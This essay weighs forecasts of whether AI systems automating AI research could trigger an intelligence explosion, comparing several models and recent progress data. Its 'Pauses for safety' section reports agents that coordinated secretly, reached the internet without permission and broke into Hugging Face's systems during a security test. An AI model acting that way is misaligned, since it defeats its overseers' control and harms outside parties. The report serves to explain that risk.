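The 9% per point is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and a fourfold gain on engineering tasks speeds up research as a whole by less than that. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would lower the figure to 4% at most. But an average over 16 points could miss a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each of those points would have added 17%, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing.

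The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the highest estimate among their sources, r would be about 2.1 and each point would need to add only 7%, so the reported gain of 9% would already be enough. If it grew 1.5-fold a year, the rate Gundlach's team found for small models, each point would need to add about 42%.

### Where the loop could weaken

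Any of the three numbers could change. If human judgement, experimental compute or inference compute were too scarce, better AI would add less to research effort. A shortage of data or training compute would weaken the third link.

AI could also cause a burst of progress that soon runs out. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts the total compute by 45%, and even making it infinitely efficient would cut the total by only 50%. After that, progress depends on the step that AI can't improve.

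The acceleration might also be confined to a narrow set of skills. AI systems can practise programming and mathematics against automatic tests, and those skills are useful in AI research. Progress in messier work may need data that better algorithms can't provide. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than one that also transforms the wider economy.

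### A slower loop through revenue

More capable models also bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues add this as a second route to acceleration. The strengths of the software and revenue loops add up, so together they can pass the threshold even if neither would alone.

They don't estimate the revenue loop, but we can do so roughly. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, while the best ECI scores have risen by about 15 points a year. If better models caused all of that growth, each point raised revenue by about 7%. If companies increased spending on training compute in proportion to revenue, the loop's strength would be 0.07 × 6.5, or nearly 0.5. Adding the 0.56 from software would bring the total to slightly above 1.

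That total is probably too high, because revenue also grows when more customers discover existing models, and companies need many of the new chips to serve those customers. The calculation also assumes that a company can buy more chips without raising their price, which is reasonable for one small buyer but not for a whole industry whose memory suppliers are nearly sold out. Any acceleration from the revenue loop would also take years, because suppliers need that long to build chip factories and power stations.

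### More tasks and cheaper labour

Tadepalli splits AI's contribution to research into two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same number of AI workers is spread over more and more tasks. A lasting acceleration therefore requires both to improve fast enough, and its pace is limited by whichever improves more slowly.

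The efficiency condition depends on the ratio of two growth rates. The compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and research staff has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Taking logarithms gives a ratio of 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, just above the required 1.

Tadepalli estimates the capability return from METR's time horizons and the lengths of its test tasks. In that data, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needed people. Better software accounts for 46% of the horizon's growth, and more compute for the rest. Counting only the software part, the capability return is 3.45, well above 1.

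Each input is uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Capability alone was fast enough in 37%, efficiency alone in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. That figure depends on the chosen ranges, and most of all on the rate of efficiency progress. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress met both conditions, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

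The central estimate is so close to 1 that small changes in the data reverse the result. If research inputs grew threefold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, Tadepalli's efficiency return would be 0.84.

Tadepalli counts only the compute used to run AI researchers, leaving out training and experiments. This probably makes an acceleration look easier than it is, because some of the progress credited to staff came from extra chips.

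### What happens after full automation?

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) begin at a later stage, imagining a company whose AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. In their scenario, all compute then stays fixed while software improves until it reaches a physical limit, which they place 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away.

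Their estimate of r starts at 1.4, a figure from computer vision research. They double it because better training methods make AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous, then raise it to 4 to include gains from post-training. They cut it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because, with hardware fixed, researchers could no longer find the easy improvements available at each new scale. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because ideas get harder to find. They allow for values from 0.4 to 3.6 and describe several of the adjustments as guesswork.

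In one forecast, there is about a 60% chance that software alone will compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it will compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, which came from both better software and more compute.

These odds depend much more on the initial jump in speed than on the feedback loop that follows. Davidson and Houlden assume that full automation will immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8, and treat each doubling within that range as equally likely. They attribute half of recent progress to software, so three years of overall progress from software alone requires six years of software gains at the recent pace. A sixfold jump would deliver that in one year without further acceleration, and the chance of a jump at least that large is 60%. Ten years of overall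 progress in one year would require a twentyfold jump, and the chance of a jump at least that large is 17%. The full simulation gives almost the same results, 57% and 18%, because cases where progress speeds up after the jump roughly balance those where it slows down.

The question is therefore whether 900 times as much research labour could make progress six times as fast on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden's formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute, which puts no ceiling on how much extra labour can speed up progress. If the elasticity were 0.7, as found in American factories, and labour and compute had equal weights, progress could become at most about five times as fast, so the sixfold jump could not happen.

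Chan and colleagues also assume full automation. They cite Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research, though two of the three uncertainty ranges extend well below 1. With the average of the underlying figures, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as today.

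Their calculation leaves out limits on compute and data, and they call the evidence on whether compute would be a bottleneck "mixed". The omission could matter a great deal. If experimental compute grew as fast as staff during the years the estimates cover, and both contributed equally to progress, then half of the progress credited to researchers would be due to compute, and r for researchers alone would be about 0.7 instead of 1.4. Each doubling would then take about 24% longer than the last, so progress would slow down even after full automation.

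### How much do scarce experiments slow research?

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, asked AI researchers how much having less compute would slow their work. According to Davidson and Houlden, the researchers said they would make progress about 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. Davidson and Houlden's own formula, which gives compute half the weight, implies a 68% slowdown for the same cut. The interviews therefore suggest that researchers can adapt to a moderate shortage better than the formula implies.

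The interviewees could probably cope with a tenth of the compute by dropping their least useful experiments. A company that suddenly had 900 times as much research labour and the same chips would face a far larger cut in compute per worker. The interviewees couldn't repeat their savings many times, so their answers may be a poor guide to a cut that large.

The AI Futures Project also considered ways to save compute, such as running smaller experiments, choosing better ones and wasting less on mistakes. Even after allowing for compute bottlenecks, it forecast that superhuman programmers would speed up AI research 5-fold and superhuman researchers 417-fold. The 417-fold figure assumes AI that is much better than any person at choosing what to try. In the CES formula with equal weights, a gain that large with a fixed supply of chips requires an elasticity of about 0.9 or more, unless better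 judgement can save compute in ways the formula doesn't capture.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, is more cautious about what intelligence can do alone. He treats research as a set of complementary tasks and estimates an elasticity of substitution between them of about 0.5, using data on research teams in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. If machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, progress is only 2.25 times as fast. If AI improves only half of those tasks this much, and the rest still depend on equipment such as microscopes, progress is 1.44 times as fast.

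Having AI take over more human tasks has a larger effect. In the same example, if perfect machines took over a quarter of the tasks that people now do, progress would be at most four times as fast. If they took over 90%, it could be 225 times as fast. For progress to be ten times as fast, AI would have to take over about half of the tasks and be almost infinitely productive at them. If it took over 80%, being ten times as productive would be enough.

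Benjamin Jones assumes a fixed research budget rather than a fixed stock of chips. Suppose a developer spends 60% of its research budget on experiments, and AI makes everything else free. The developer could then spend the other 40% on more compute, and in Jones's formula progress would be up to 2.8 times as fast. If it couldn't get any more chips, the limit would be 1.7 times. Jones suggests that superintelligent AI could speed up software design enormously because nearly all the work is thinking, but says fields dominated by experiments would gain much less. AI research could belong to either group, depending on how much smaller its experiments can be made.

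| Model | What it holds fixed | Compute for experiments | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Human staff and chips, in the main version | Part of research effort; a shortage weakens the loop | Each ECI point must add 15% to research; the estimate is 9% |
| Tadepalli | Human staff and inference compute | Left out, as is training compute | Acceleration in 49% of simulations |
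| Davidson and Houlden | All compute, after full automation | Half the weight, with an elasticity of 1 | About 60% for over three years of progress in one, about 20% for over ten |
| Chan and colleagues | Compute, after full automation | Left out of the calculation | r of 1.2–1.9; ten times the pace in about 1.5 years |
| AI Futures Project | Varies by estimate | A tenfold cut slows research by about 40% | 5-fold speed-up from superhuman programmers, 417-fold from superhuman researchers |
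| Benjamin Jones | Research budget and prices | One of many tasks that may hold back the rest | A tenfold speed-up needs about half of human tasks automated |

The largest speed-ups in the table come from forecasters who assume that AI can do all or nearly all of the research. Speed-ups are smaller in forecasts where people still do some tasks. Cunningham and colleagues, who rely most on what AI has done so far, find no self-sustaining acceleration yet.

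### What has happened so far?

AI progress was fast in 2025 and 2026, but it didn't clearly speed up. The best ECI score has risen by roughly 14 to 16 points a year since 2024, which is close to what we would expect without any help from AI systems doing research. If training compute quadruples each year and efficiency triples, effective compute grows 12-fold. At 6.5 points per natural-log unit of effective compute, that adds about 16 points a year.

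If AI had doubled the speed of software progress, efficiency would have risen ninefold a year instead of threefold, and the score would have gained about 23 points, seven more than without the doubling. That difference should be visible over a full year, but over three months it would be less than two points, too small to distinguish from the error in any one model's score. Anthropic, which can see its own unreleased models, has likewise found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI.

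Yet the laboratories report that AI is doing much more of their work. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the code that Anthropic approves rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. Each engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Google says its staff use AI to some degree in almost all technical design and coding.

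These figures are compatible with steady progress. If AI did that 26% of the work instantly and for free, and people did the other 74% as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. In Benjamin Jones's formula, which lets researchers partly make up for a scarce task with more of the others, the limit would be about 1.8 times. Both are below Anthropic's test of a twofold acceleration. The 26% measures staff time, so it excludes the time and compute that experiments take.

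The amount of code merged is an even weaker guide to progress, because an engineer who merges eight times as much may be adding less important features. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

The rapid rise in AI's share from 1% to 26% still matters, because if the share reached 80% or 90%, the same formula would allow progress 25 to 100 times as fast, as long as AI was good enough at the work and experiments didn't become the limit. An ECI trend that ends in 2026 can't rule that out. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). At that pace, the ECI would rise by about 45 points a year.

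### Why steady progress is hard to interpret

If compute were the bottleneck, models would keep improving at about the usual rate even as AI systems wrote more code and proposed more experiments. Laboratories could run only as many experiments as their chips allowed, and new chips would keep arriving at about the usual rate.

The same trend could also mean that the laboratories had adapted very well. Suppose the growth of training compute slowed from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year. That alone would lower the ECI's growth from 16 points a year to about 13. To keep it at 16, developers would have to raise efficiency growth from threefold to 4.8-fold a year, which means software progress about 40% faster. Someone looking only at the index would then see neither change.

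Ideas may also have become harder to find. Chipmakers came to need 18 times as many researchers to sustain Moore's law, and AI laboratories may likewise have needed all the extra work from their AI systems just to keep their progress from slowing.

The laboratories' compute figures could distinguish between these explanations, but companies have published few of them since 2024. If training compute grew more slowly while the ECI kept rising at the same rate, that would be good evidence of adaptation. If compute grew as fast as before and the amount of AI labour multiplied, but progress did not speed up, a bottleneck would be the better explanation.

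### Pauses for safety

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training work in 2026 because of safety concerns, which makes the trend even harder to interpret. One cause of the pauses was an incident in July involving roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete a security test separately. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

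A pause in training can hide an acceleration in progress. If a developer stopped training its best models for two months of a year and its score still rose by 15 points, it progressed at a rate of 18 points a year during the other ten. That calculation could exaggerate the underlying speed, however, because researchers can keep analysing results and planning experiments during a pause and then catch up quickly. Pauses also delay releases, and a model's progress shows up in the ECI only when outsiders can test it, so a score might stay flat for several months and then jump even though the research advanced smoothly.

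Developers paused work because their agents had become capable enough to cause serious harm, so forecasters cannot simply subtract the pauses as random interruptions. If more capable agents need more supervision, the time people spend checking them could become a bottleneck that gets worse as AI improves. Davidson and Houlden explicitly assume that nobody pauses to understand what the AI is doing or to make it safe.

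Public opposition could also slow the supply of compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that local resistance led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If such cancellations become common, compute will grow more slowly even where chips, power and money are available.
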